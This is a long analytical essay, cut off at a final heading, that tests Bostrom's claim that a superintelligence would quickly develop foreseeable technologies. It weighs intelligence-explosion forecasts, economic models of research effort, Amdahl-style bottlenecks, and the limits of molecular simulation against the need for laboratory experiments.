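# Technologies a superintelligence might develop quickly: molecular manufacturing, advanced weapons and life extension

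## The claim that a superintelligence would quickly build whatever we can foresee

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity. In a short 2003 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used roughly this definition to argue that the first superintelligence would probably develop any technology that people can already foresee, and do so quickly. Forecasters have since repeated this claim in many forms. If Bostrom is right, inventions that now look centuries away could arrive soon after the first superintelligence does.

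### The passage of 2003

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) sets a high standard for what counts as a superintelligence. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, doesn't qualify because it was good only at chess. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no single person can, but they don't qualify either because they aren't single minds. Nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community", for example. An intellect that did qualify would be better at research than any human, and possibly better than all humans together, so it would speed up progress in every other field.

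Among the technologies such an intellect would likely develop, he names molecular manufacturing, which means making products to atomic precision with machines that guide reactive molecules into place. Under it he lists eight applications:

- very powerful computers
- advanced weaponry, "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power"
- space travel and von Neumann probes, which are interstellar spacecraft that reproduce themselves
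- an end to ageing and disease
- fine control of human mood, emotion and motivation
- uploading: scanning a particular brain and running the same algorithms on a computer, so that memory and personality survive
- revival of cryonics patients, people whose bodies or heads a company froze after death in the hope of later repair
- fully realistic virtual reality

Bostrom's wording makes all eight of these predictions depend on molecular manufacturing, and his footnote to the list cites a single book about it. So if molecular manufacturing cannot work, or takes a century, his argument for the whole list fails. Some items might still arrive another way (ordinary biology might slow ageing, and ordinary chip factories will certainly make better computers), but each would then need its own argument, which the paper does not give.

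The engineer K. Eric Drexler's claims for molecular manufacturing help explain why so much rests on this one technology. According to a summary by the foundation Open Philanthropy, his figures include computers that perform 10^16 instructions per second per watt and production systems that double the capital stock in under 10^4 seconds, or just under three hours. Drexler also argued that nanofactories, proposed systems in which many molecular machines build parts and join them into large products, could quickly make more nanofactories. Anyone who accepts those figures has little reason to expect the years that industry normally needs to go from a prototype to mass production.

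The rest of the case for speed relies on a superintelligence being software. Once one exists, another copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware that runs it, and the superintelligence could also improve its own code and design better hardware for itself. Bostrom does not say how fast "speedily" is. His closest estimate, "perhaps a matter of days rather than years", is for the passage from roughly human-level AI to full superintelligence "with revolutionary applications", and it is unclear whether those applications would exist by then or only be within reach. He does not discuss how long experiments would take, or who would build the first machine and from what, though he does call the whole paper a "cartoonish sketch".

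The claim matters a good deal to the rest of his argument. He thinks the first superintelligence could well be unrivalled, partly because it would plan better than anyone and partly because of the technologies it could develop. He concludes that its designers must get its goals right at the start because it would be so powerful. The benefits he expects, such as indefinite lifespans, also depend on these technologies, as does his view that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology.

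### Where the claim came from, and where it went

The idea is about forty years older than the paper. The British statistician I. J. Good set it out in a short essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He suggested that once people had built a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of Newton for only a little more. They could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a better one. Good thought this would lead to an "explosive development in science", by which he meant progress far faster than science had ever made. Medicine would advance greatly every month, and the elimination of disease would lead to overpopulation. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

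Good's wrong date doesn't refute the mechanism, but it shows that he had no reliable way to use the mechanism to predict a date, and neither do his successors.

An editor of the volume added a dissent at the foot of the essay. The editor wrote that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them, and that human scientists might draw on clues from experience that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor's example, psychical research, now looks like a poor choice, but the objection still holds because how quickly a problem can be solved depends on the problem as well as on the solver.

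Three years later, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the argument its best-known form. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Bostrom repeats the line about the last invention almost word for word.

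Good described a machine that could design things quickly, but not a way to build them quickly. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which Bostrom cites in his footnote, proposed one. It combined automated engineering, in which software does the design work, with "assemblers", molecular machines that would build what the software had designed. Bostrom's passage more or less combines Good's premise with Drexler's assemblers.

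Recent versions of the claim give shorter and more definite timelines. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, expects a large population of superhuman AI agents to develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology "a year or two into this process". Denain and Ho (2026) quote her in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, lists drastically longer healthy lives among the possible gains and nanotechnology among the dangers.

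The forum post *The future will be weirder than that* argues that another 500 years of ordinary progress would surely bring nanotechnology and self-replicating probes, so superhuman AI that works 100 times faster could have them in about five years. This assumes that all 500 years would be spent thinking. If a tenth of those years went on experiments that no amount of thought could speed up, the total would be about 55 years, with 50 for the experiments and four and a half for everything else.

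### What counts as foreseeable

Bostrom never defines "foresee". He contrasts the technologies we can foresee with others of which we are "as yet clueless", and the sensible reading is that a technology counts as foreseeable if known physics permits it and somebody has a rough design. This excludes a faster-than-light ship, which known physics doesn't permit. It also excludes a cure that works by some mechanism nobody has thought of, though a superintelligence might well find it.

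The eight items pass this test to different degrees. There is a design from the 1980s for self-reproducing probes, but the paper names no mechanism for fine control of mood. Disarming a nuclear power is an odd item on the list because it means defeating an opponent who will resist, and we cannot tell from physics alone whether a given weapon would do that.

Exploratory engineering tries to foresee technologies rigorously, by using known physics to work out what people can't yet build but could in the future. Drexler coined the name, according to the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*. The work resembles the first phase of ordinary design, but according to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*, it leads to an understanding of what a future manufacturing process could produce rather than to a product. In the abstract of a seminar at the Santa Fe Institute, Drexler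 says the method can answer a "limited but illuminating" range of questions.

Exploratory engineering cannot predict when a technology will arrive. Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter of a popular book on nanotechnology, states that the behaviour of molecular machines can be calculated, but that timetables "can't be calculated from the laws of nature" and people can only guess at them. Exploratory engineering therefore supports Bostrom's claim about what a superintelligence could build, but not his claim that it would build it "speedily".

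The method has had real successes, and Epoch AI's essay describes two. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds that space travel needs, 41 years before one got there. His rocket equation says

Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

where Δv is the speed the rocket gains, v the speed of its exhaust, m₀ its mass with fuel and m₁ its mass once the fuel has burnt. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. Burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so (leaving out gravity and air resistance during the climb) the fuelled rocket must weigh about 13 times as much as the empty one. That is hard, but engineers can do it, especially in stages. With gunpowder, at something like 1 kilometre per second, the ratio comes out above 70,000. Tsiolkovsky could rule out one fuel and recommend another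 without lighting either.

The other success is Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for communications satellites, which was about 19 years ahead of its time. A satellite some 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth in one day, so it appears motionless in the sky. Three of them can relay radio, television and telephone signals almost everywhere.

Both men were right about what was possible but left most of the work undone. Tsiolkovsky's equation doesn't cover pumps, cooling or guidance. The first rocket to reach space, a German V-2 in 1944, burned alcohol instead of hydrogen and was developed in a wartime weapons programme. Clarke pictured his satellites as crewed stations. The open question for Bostrom's claim is how much of those 41 and 19 years a much better mind could have saved, and how much went on building and testing engines, some of which exploded.

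Two chosen successes are also very weak evidence of how often the method works. Denain and Ho admit that they selected the examples to make their point and that the record might look much worse if all the failures were included. People remember Tsiolkovsky because rockets flew. Nobody has counted how many such proposals were published in his time, and exploratory engineering is a good guide if two out of three came true but a poor one if it was two out of two hundred. Denain and Ho do think the record of futurists in general "really doesn't look so bad", and they point out that showing a plausible path to a technology is easier than predicting when it will arrive.

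### From a design to a technology in use

"Develop" covers several kinds of work. Someone developing a treatment that stops ageing must first design it, which means picking targets in the body, choosing molecules and predicting what they do. Some of those predictions will be wrong, so the design needs experiments, and these take time because ageing is slow. Someone must then make a first working version with the instruments and materials that exist at the time. Mass production needs factories, energy and supply chains. Finally, doctors, regulators and patients affect how the treatment is used, just as an enemy affects how a weapon is used.

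Good's and Bostrom's arguments apply most directly to design, though a superintelligence would presumably also choose better experiments, waste fewer of them and run factories well. But a hundredfold gain in design means a hundredfold gain overall only if the other work shrinks in proportion, and whether it would has to be argued separately for each technology. Virtual reality might need little more than good hardware and software, while even a well-designed interstellar probe would take years to reach another star.

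### The question that forecasters skipped

Denain and Ho made this complaint in July 2026. They divide forecasts like Cotra's into two claims. The first, which they find "quite plausible", is that once AI systems do all of AI research, they will quickly become far better than human experts. The second is that enough such systems could build nanotechnology or starships within a couple of years, which amounts to saying that these technologies are held back mainly by a shortage of excellent workers. Forecasters have studied the first claim at length but the second very little. Yet some technologies are harder to build than others no matter who builds them, as a nuclear weapon is harder to make than an axe.

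Their remedy, as Epoch AI's essay lays it out, has three steps:

1. Pick a technology and define it concretely. Their example is a probe that lands in a new star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State the assumptions about AI: say, systems that can replace any remote worker and need one H100 (a data-centre chip made by Nvidia) apiece to run. How many there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control belong here too.
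3. Estimate how long those systems would take, or what resources they would need.

They think forecasts of economic growth are a poor substitute, because someone could know that world output had risen a hundredfold without knowing whether brain uploading had arrived. Existing exploratory engineering comes closer but leaves out the AI. They know of one public analysis that combines the two, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that abundant robot labour could build.

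The essay is an informal newsletter piece that gives its authors' own views, not Epoch AI's. They make none of the estimates they ask for, and their claim that "almost nobody" works on this is an impression, not a survey result. Still, the 2003 passage fits their description well, because it devotes a good deal of space to how capable the machine would be and a line or less to each technology.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) makes a related argument, that the prominent debates about AI's future are at bottom philosophical disagreements over how technology changes, more than material disagreements over the technologies themselves. Bostrom had in effect taken a side in that dispute when he warned against using the history of other breakthroughs to predict the arrival of superintelligence.

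Some forecasters would answer that the estimates are not worth making. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to sceptics of fast change, expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to emerge so capable that every calculation of what it "can't possibly do" will be moot. That may be true of many such calculations, but it is too broad as a general rule, because forecasters who accepted it would never have to ask whether a technology would take a month or a century to develop.

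Denain and Ho have a better way to reason about minds that nobody can model. They imagine a billion AI systems, each only as good as the top human experts at nearly every mental task. If analysis shows that these systems could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter systems could too, however they think. A negative answer would be less conclusive, because a smarter system might find an easier route. But anyone who still expected fast nanotechnology would then have to say which ability, beyond that of the best human experts, makes the difference.

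## How much faster research goes when thinking is cheap

A billion AI systems as good as the best human experts would outnumber today's roughly ten million researchers by about a hundred to one. Research would probably not go a hundred times faster, since economists find that progress rises by much less than the number of researchers does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, applies the economists' methods to AI and still concludes that a century of technological progress in less than a decade is more likely than not.

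### The idea production function

MacAskill and Moorhouse use an idea production function, an equation that relates research effort to the speed of technological progress:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. Economists measure it as total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. S is research effort, measured by the number of researchers, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The exponents λ and β stand for two kinds of diminishing returns.

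"Stepping on toes" is the loss from having more researchers work at the same time, mainly because they duplicate one another's work. The paper sets λ at 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast (100^0.75). "Fishing out" is the loss from past success, because people find the easy ideas first and the remaining ones take more work. With β at 2.4, each doubling of A makes further growth about five times as hard (2^2.4 ≈ 5.3).

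The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues assumed the first value and estimated the second from data for 1930 to 2015. They found that the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold over that period while the rate of progress stayed roughly the same.

If research effort grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A eventually settles at λ/β times that rate. Effort has grown by about 4 per cent a year, so A grows by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year. Over a century, that multiplies A by about 3.5, and "a century of progress" here means only that increase. The figure covers the whole economy and can't be used to predict which inventions would arrive.

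### A century in a decade

To fit that century into ten years, technology must grow ten times as fast as usual. MacAskill and Moorhouse work out the effort this takes in two steps:

1. Effort jumps at the start to 10^(1/0.75) ≈ 21.5 times its present level. A tenfold jump would not be enough, because of stepping on toes.
2. Effort then grows by 40 per cent a year, ten times the usual rate, to keep up with fishing out. Over ten years that is another factor of about 29.

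Multiplying the two gives about 620 times today's research effort. If effort climbs steadily instead of jumping, it must roughly double every year, or grow about 1,000-fold over the decade, according to the paper's calculations.

The answer depends a lot on λ, which nobody knows well. The same two steps would require about 2,900 times today's effort if λ were 0.5, the bottom of the paper's plausible range, and about 290 times if it were 1. λ may well be higher for AI than for people. The economists Ekerdt and Wu argue that about half of the apparent stepping on toes comes from a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession expands, and copies of an AI system don't get worse as their number grows.

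To estimate whether AI could supply that much effort, MacAskill and Moorhouse count AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers who would make the same contribution. On early 2025 trends, more efficient software let the same hardware run about ten times as many systems each year, and the amount of hardware grew about 2.5-fold, so effort could grow 25-fold a year. Their conservative case begins when AI matches the whole human research workforce, and assumes that training runs stop growing and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. Effort then grows only fivefold a year, or about ten million times over the decade, and the equation gives more than three hundred years of progress.

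Diminishing returns are already severe in that result, since ten million times the effort produces about thirty times the speed. But Bloom's team fitted the equation to a 20-fold rise in researchers over most of a century, and MacAskill and Moorhouse apply it to a rise from the equivalent of ten million researchers to a hundred trillion in ten years.

Comparing a superintelligence to a number of human researchers may also understate what it could do. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, beat a "world" team in which four very strong players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. A few much better minds might achieve what no number of ordinary ones could. But most researchers can't find the properties of a new material by thinking alone, as a chess player can find the best move.

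### Equipment, waiting and duplicated work

Researchers also need instruments, materials and people to run experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse add these by splitting research effort into cognitive labour C and physical inputs P:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 is roughly labour's share of spending on research and development. If physical inputs don't grow at all, the initial jump must be about 3.7 times larger, or 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold. Over the whole decade, the requirement rises from about 620-fold to about 10,000-fold, which matches the paper's own allowance. The paper's conservative case still supplies a thousand times that amount.

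But the formula probably overstates how much extra thinking can help, because it assumes that thought can replace equipment without limit. By the formula, a laboratory that lost nine-tenths of its equipment could keep up its pace by employing 2.7 times as many thinkers. One that lost all but a millionth could do so with about 370 times as many, which is hard to believe of any real laboratory.

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, makes the opposite assumption, that thought cannot replace the rest of the work at all. He borrows Amdahl's law from computer design. If AI can speed up a fraction f of the work by a factor s, the whole goes faster by

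1 / (1 − f + f/s)

When AI does 40 per cent of the work 90 times faster, the research as a whole goes only about 65 per cent faster, and even an infinitely fast AI would raise that only to about 67 per cent. A tenfold speed-up needs f, the share of the work that AI speeds up, to be at least 0.9. Duraisamy admits that the analysis is simplistic. Its main fault is that it treats f as fixed, whereas researchers with much more AI thinking available would reorganise their work to depend less on the slow parts.

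MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways to raise f. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing and running the most useful ones and analysing their results. AI researchers could also reanalyse old data, and simulations could replace some experiments in fields such as materials science. Firms would have strong reasons to buy more equipment and run more experiments in parallel, using people at first and robots later. These suggestions are plausible, but MacAskill and Moorhouse don't estimate how much they would raise f.

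Their other reply is that overall progress is an average. Even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still, they argue, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could add up to a century's worth. (They concede in a note that adding up progress this way isn't straightforward, since a sector that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy.) This may support the claim that a century of progress could happen in a decade, but it doesn't support Bostrom's list. He predicted an end to ageing, which would require progress in medicine itself.

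A footnote in the same paper gives a less favourable model. It covers the possibility that a growing workforce takes on the easily divided tasks first, until almost nothing is left for newcomers to do except wait for experiments. The growth rate then depends on the logarithm of effort:

growth rate of A = θ × ln(S)

MacAskill and Moorhouse leave out fishing out, and choose θ and the units of S so that extra effort helps as much at today's level as it did before. Multiplying effort by ten million then raises growth from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year, a factor of about 13. If effort rises fivefold a year, growth reaches that rate only at the end of the decade. The formula then gives about 70 years of progress over the ten years, and fishing out would reduce this further. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that on this model the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear".

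So two formulas that give the same result for a small increase in effort today give very different results for a very large one, about 70 years of progress versus more than 300. We can't tell from past data which is closer to the truth, because the number of researchers has never grown by nearly that much.

Trammell (2026), the economist who suggested the logarithmic formula, has since examined the problem further in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. The paper begins with a difference between research and ordinary production. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that write the same paper have produced only one paper. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

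In his example, engineers want to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. Even a huge number of today's engineers couldn't do this in ten minutes with today's tools, because they must find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. These are serial bottlenecks, steps that must wait for earlier ones and that extra workers cannot shorten. An accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once, but someone would have to build it first.

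Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", and in his model progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for using them together. What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how fast that technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual forecasts of an explosion stand.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
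- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Nobody has measured which of these is right. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents start repeating each other's work. He expects machines to be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their notes, and he thinks they could gain in judgement and variety as well as in number. He still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he objects to how confident the forecasts are, especially about dates.

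### Whether AI research can speed itself up

All these estimates assume that AI systems already do nearly all the thinking in research and keep growing in number. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines how that might happen. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and people who work at OpenAI and Anthropic.

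The AI research workforce could be large from the first day. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of text) a day, and AI models have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. This estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and it assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than present ones.

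Whether such a workforce could keep accelerating depends on its return to research effort, r, which is λ divided by β. Roughly, r is the number of times AI software doubles in quality when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement in the software adds enough research effort to make the next one come sooner, and if r is below 1, progress fades. Chan and colleagues take central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from work on three branches of AI research. With r at the average of those estimates and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

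The estimates of r are very uncertain. Two of the three 90 per cent intervals include values below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. The calculation also uses a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. This is the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect and is hard to believe for a workforce of millions. Keeping r the same but lowering λ to 0.75 stretches the 17 months to about 30. The forecast still holds after this change, but it would not hold if r were below 1.

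For the economy as a whole, the values that MacAskill and Moorhouse use give an r of about 0.3. So even if AI research can sustain its own acceleration, research on most other technologies probably can't. It would keep accelerating only while AI research supplied it with more and better researchers.

Chan and colleagues discuss four things that could slow AI research. The first is diminishing returns. The second is the need for computing power to run experiments and data for training. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone could not produce explosive progress. Third, some tasks may be hard to automate. Fourth, some steps take time, especially training runs, which can last three months or more.

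Researchers disagree about how much a few hard-to-automate tasks would slow progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likens gains in efficiency to population growth, because they let more automated researchers run on the same hardware. If those researchers still can't do some essential part of the job, the humans who do it become the bottleneck and growth slows. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more optimistic. They simulate an economy that automates all software research and 5 per cent of research elsewhere, and growth in the model becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough, but there is little evidence about how fast it will spread through the hardest tasks.

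Chan and colleagues concede that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains and regulators impose their own requirements. This concession matters more for Bostrom's claim than any of the points above, because a reader can accept the paper's whole argument about AI and still reject the claim that a superintelligence would "speedily" develop molecular manufacturing or end ageing.

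### How much AI research AI does now

According to Anthropic's measurements of its own product, which Chan and colleagues report, AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

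Productivity has risen by less than the share of code written by AI might suggest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collects the available estimates. Technical workers surveyed by METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported a gain of about fourfold for one of its models. AI systems usually beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours to work on a well-defined optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

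Cunningham's team then asks whether AI progress could already accelerate without more people or hardware. This requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

- the return to research effort, which they put at about 1
- the rise in research productivity that comes from better AI
- the rise in AI capability that comes from more efficient algorithms, which they put at about 6.5

The middle quantity must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. They estimate from engineers' reported gains that it has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The product is roughly 0.6, so AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration, although they see signs that the loop is getting stronger.

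This is evidence against a self-sustaining loop today, but not strong evidence. If the return to research effort were 1.9, the top of the range Chan's team reports, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent, below the measured 9 per cent. The two groups define research effort somewhat differently, so the comparison is rough. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration "very rough", and they have almost no data on how much AI companies spend running AI for research.

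They also raise the possibility that an AI system might become extremely good at the narrow task of making algorithms more efficient, where a computer can check every attempt quickly, without improving as much at anything else. AI research could then speed up dramatically while chemistry and engineering barely sped up.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that even much better AI would change the world quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they expect its large economic effects to take decades. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the applications people build with those methods, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. A breakthrough in methods doesn't necessarily speed up the other two. Factories gained little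 from electricity for decades after the first power stations, until their owners redesigned them around electric motors.

This is a stronger argument than the claim that AI will stop improving, because it allows for very capable AI. An inventor often learns what is wrong with a new machine only after people have used it in many conditions, and then has to change it and wait again. Better thinking may reduce the number of rounds but cannot make each round instantaneous, which is the same limit Trammell describes with his robot factory. Users will also insist on caution where failure could kill someone, however clever the designer is.

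So far, the evidence from ordinary companies fits this view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, and on average they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three. AI companies have moved much faster. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But companies that make software for their own use have less to rebuild than a factory or a hospital does, so other organisations may not adopt AI as quickly.

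The AI Futures Project replies that self-improving AI will soon make such limits irrelevant, but this mostly assumes what Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue more convincingly that governments and companies that saw a rival gain from faster research would have an enormous incentive to remove delays they now accept.

Another answer is that developing a technology is different from getting it widely adopted. Electricity took decades to transform industry because thousands of owners had to rebuild their factories, but a single government can build a new weapon without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. The analogy with electricity is therefore better evidence about how soon most people would benefit from a treatment for ageing than about how soon one state could have a dangerous weapon. Developing either one would still require experiments.

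Fields differ greatly in how much experimental work they need. Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks slow down the rest. He applies this to fields as different as software design and cancer treatment. A programmer can test a new algorithm in seconds, while a doctor may need years to find out whether a treatment keeps patients alive, so a superintelligence could transform software design in months and still be waiting for results in cancer treatment.

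## What can be calculated and what must be tried in the laboratory

The more experiments a superintelligence could replace with calculation, the less time it would wait for results. Engineers can calculate a spacecraft's path years ahead because gravity follows a simple law, only a few bodies matter, and astronomers have measured where those bodies are. Chemists also know their basic law, quantum mechanics, which describes how electrons behave, and electrons determine almost everything in chemistry. But every electron in a molecule repels every other one, and the work of solving the equations of quantum mechanics exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons.

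Chemists therefore use approximations. An engineer can rely on an approximate calculation if the design has a margin larger than the error. A thick, stiff machine part will keep its shape even if the computed forces are off by a tenth, but a small error in the computed energy of a chemical reaction can lead to a wrong prediction of whether the reaction will happen.

### Simulating molecules

Molecular dynamics needs the least computing of the main methods. It treats atoms as balls that push and pull on one another according to a set of formulas called a force field. The computer works out the force on each atom, moves every atom a tiny step and repeats. Each step covers about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), so simulating one millisecond, roughly how long many proteins take to fold, requires a trillion steps. If each step takes a thousandth of a second to compute, the whole simulation takes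 about 32 years. More processors can shorten each step, but the steps must still be done in order, so calculation has serial bottlenecks too. Ordinary force fields also fix in advance which atoms are bonded, so they can't describe a chemical reaction.

Density functional theory (DFT) calculates a molecule's energy from the density of its electrons at each point, which is much easier than tracking every electron's relation to every other. The method would be exact if the formula for one term were known. This term is the exchange-correlation energy, which covers the ways electrons avoid one another, and chemists have to choose among many approximate formulas for it. The simpler ones miss much of the van der Waals attraction, a weak pull between neighbouring molecules, and often put the energy barrier to a reaction too low. Errors of several kilocalories per mole are common. At room temperature,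 an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole in the barrier changes the predicted speed of the reaction tenfold, and an error of 4 changes it about 850-fold.

Coupled cluster is more accurate. It starts from a rough solution in which each electron feels only the average effect of the others, and adds corrections for pairs and triples of electrons that move together. For small, ordinary molecules, the standard version is usually accurate to within about one kilocalorie per mole. It is less reliable for half-broken bonds and many metal compounds, because the rough solution is a poor starting point for them.

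The greater accuracy of coupled cluster requires much more computation. Computing time grows roughly as n³ for density functional theory (DFT) and as n⁷ for standard coupled cluster, where n is the number of electrons. Doubling the size of the system therefore multiplies the work by 2³ = 8 for DFT and by 2⁷ = 128 for coupled cluster. If a coupled-cluster calculation on 10 atoms takes an hour, the same calculation takes more than five days for 20 atoms, nearly two years for 40 and about 240 years for 80. A computer a million times faster could handle a system only about seven times larger in the same time, since 7.2⁷ is roughly a million.

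Better algorithms help more than better computers do. Chemists have developed versions of coupled cluster that neglect most interactions between distant electrons, and in 2013 one group applied such a version to a protein of 644 atoms. But that calculation gave the energy of a single fixed arrangement of the atoms, and simulating a moving molecule takes millions of such calculations.

Machine-learned force fields are the largest recent advance in these calculations. They are neural networks trained on quantum calculations to predict the forces between atoms in new arrangements. In 2025 Meta, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and their partners released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. Networks trained on it can predict forces about 10,000 times faster than DFT. Chemists can now simulate reactions among thousands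 of atoms with close to DFT's accuracy, which used to take far too much computing time.

But such a network also learns DFT's errors, and it may fail on arrangements unlike those it was trained on. Researchers at Microsoft have worked on the first problem by training a network on more accurate calculations to supply DFT's missing term. Its errors are within about one kilocalorie per mole for certain energies of small molecules. Chemists still need experiments to check predictions for new kinds of surfaces or reactions.

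### The dispute over how many experiments a superintelligence needs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligence could kill everyone, think it would need fewer experiments than most people expect. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they concede that even very fast minds must sometimes wait for results. But they list several ways to wait less:

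- find the answer in data that people already have
- replace a slow test with a quicker one that is just as reliable
- run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel
- run several tests at once and untangle the mixed results afterwards
- build devices that speed up the experiments, such as a bacterium that makes a whole set of drugs from one order
- build something that works whichever of the leading guesses is true

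Good scientists already do these things, and a superintelligence would presumably do them better, but the examples are less convincing. The Human Genome Project finished two years early because its scientists improved their methods, but it still took 13 years. Einstein's general relativity was persuasive before astronomers tested it with new observations in 1919, because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. His theory left almost nothing to adjust, though, and astronomers had tracked Mercury for centuries. But a living cell has thousands of interacting parts, many of which nobody has measured.

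Building for every possibility also quickly becomes impractical. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the builders of navigation satellites planned for two cases, one with Einstein's correction to the clocks and one without. Ten independent yes-or-no questions would give 1,024 cases.

In an online debate, a commenter who says he runs a molecular nanotechnology company takes nearly the opposite view. In his experience, even simulations that take days or weeks to run don't match laboratory results. He says some reactions that had been predicted precisely by simulations needing little computing power did not work as expected when researchers tried them. He thinks molecular nanotechnology will take years of laboratory work, whether a human or a machine does the thinking.

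Some of his technical claims are overstated. He suggests that a method whose computing time grows as n⁷ can handle nothing larger than helium, but chemists routinely use coupled cluster on molecules of a dozen atoms or more. He also claims that DFT ignores exchange and correlation, but it approximates both, and widely used corrections add the van der Waals attraction.

The commenter's argument about data is much better. Yudkowsky often points out that critics once doubted whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. In a passage that the critical post *Contra EY* quotes, he remarks that this doubt is heard less often since the AI system AlphaFold 2 did it. The commenter replies that AlphaFold could learn from a public collection of measured protein structures, which now holds hundreds of thousands. Nobody has a comparable collection for the reactions that molecular manufacturing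 needs. A superintelligence could invent many models that fit the existing data but disagree about a new reaction, and it would have to try the reaction to find out which was right. The commenter compares this to having a billion years to work out how many fingers someone is holding up behind his back.

One of the commenter's opponents answers that a superintelligence might see patterns in old data that people have missed, or restrict itself to materials that are easy to predict. The commenter accepts that AI could find good approximations, but only with new experiments. He also thinks it could greatly speed up the design of large, rigid parts, for which force fields that need little computation are good enough. They still disagree mainly about how much new data is needed, and neither has an estimate. The commenter's years of practice are better evidence than an analogy with Einstein, but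 he doesn't say how much of that time he spent waiting for instruments and how much he spent deciding, building and repairing, which a superintelligence could do considerably faster.

### Amodei's limiting factors

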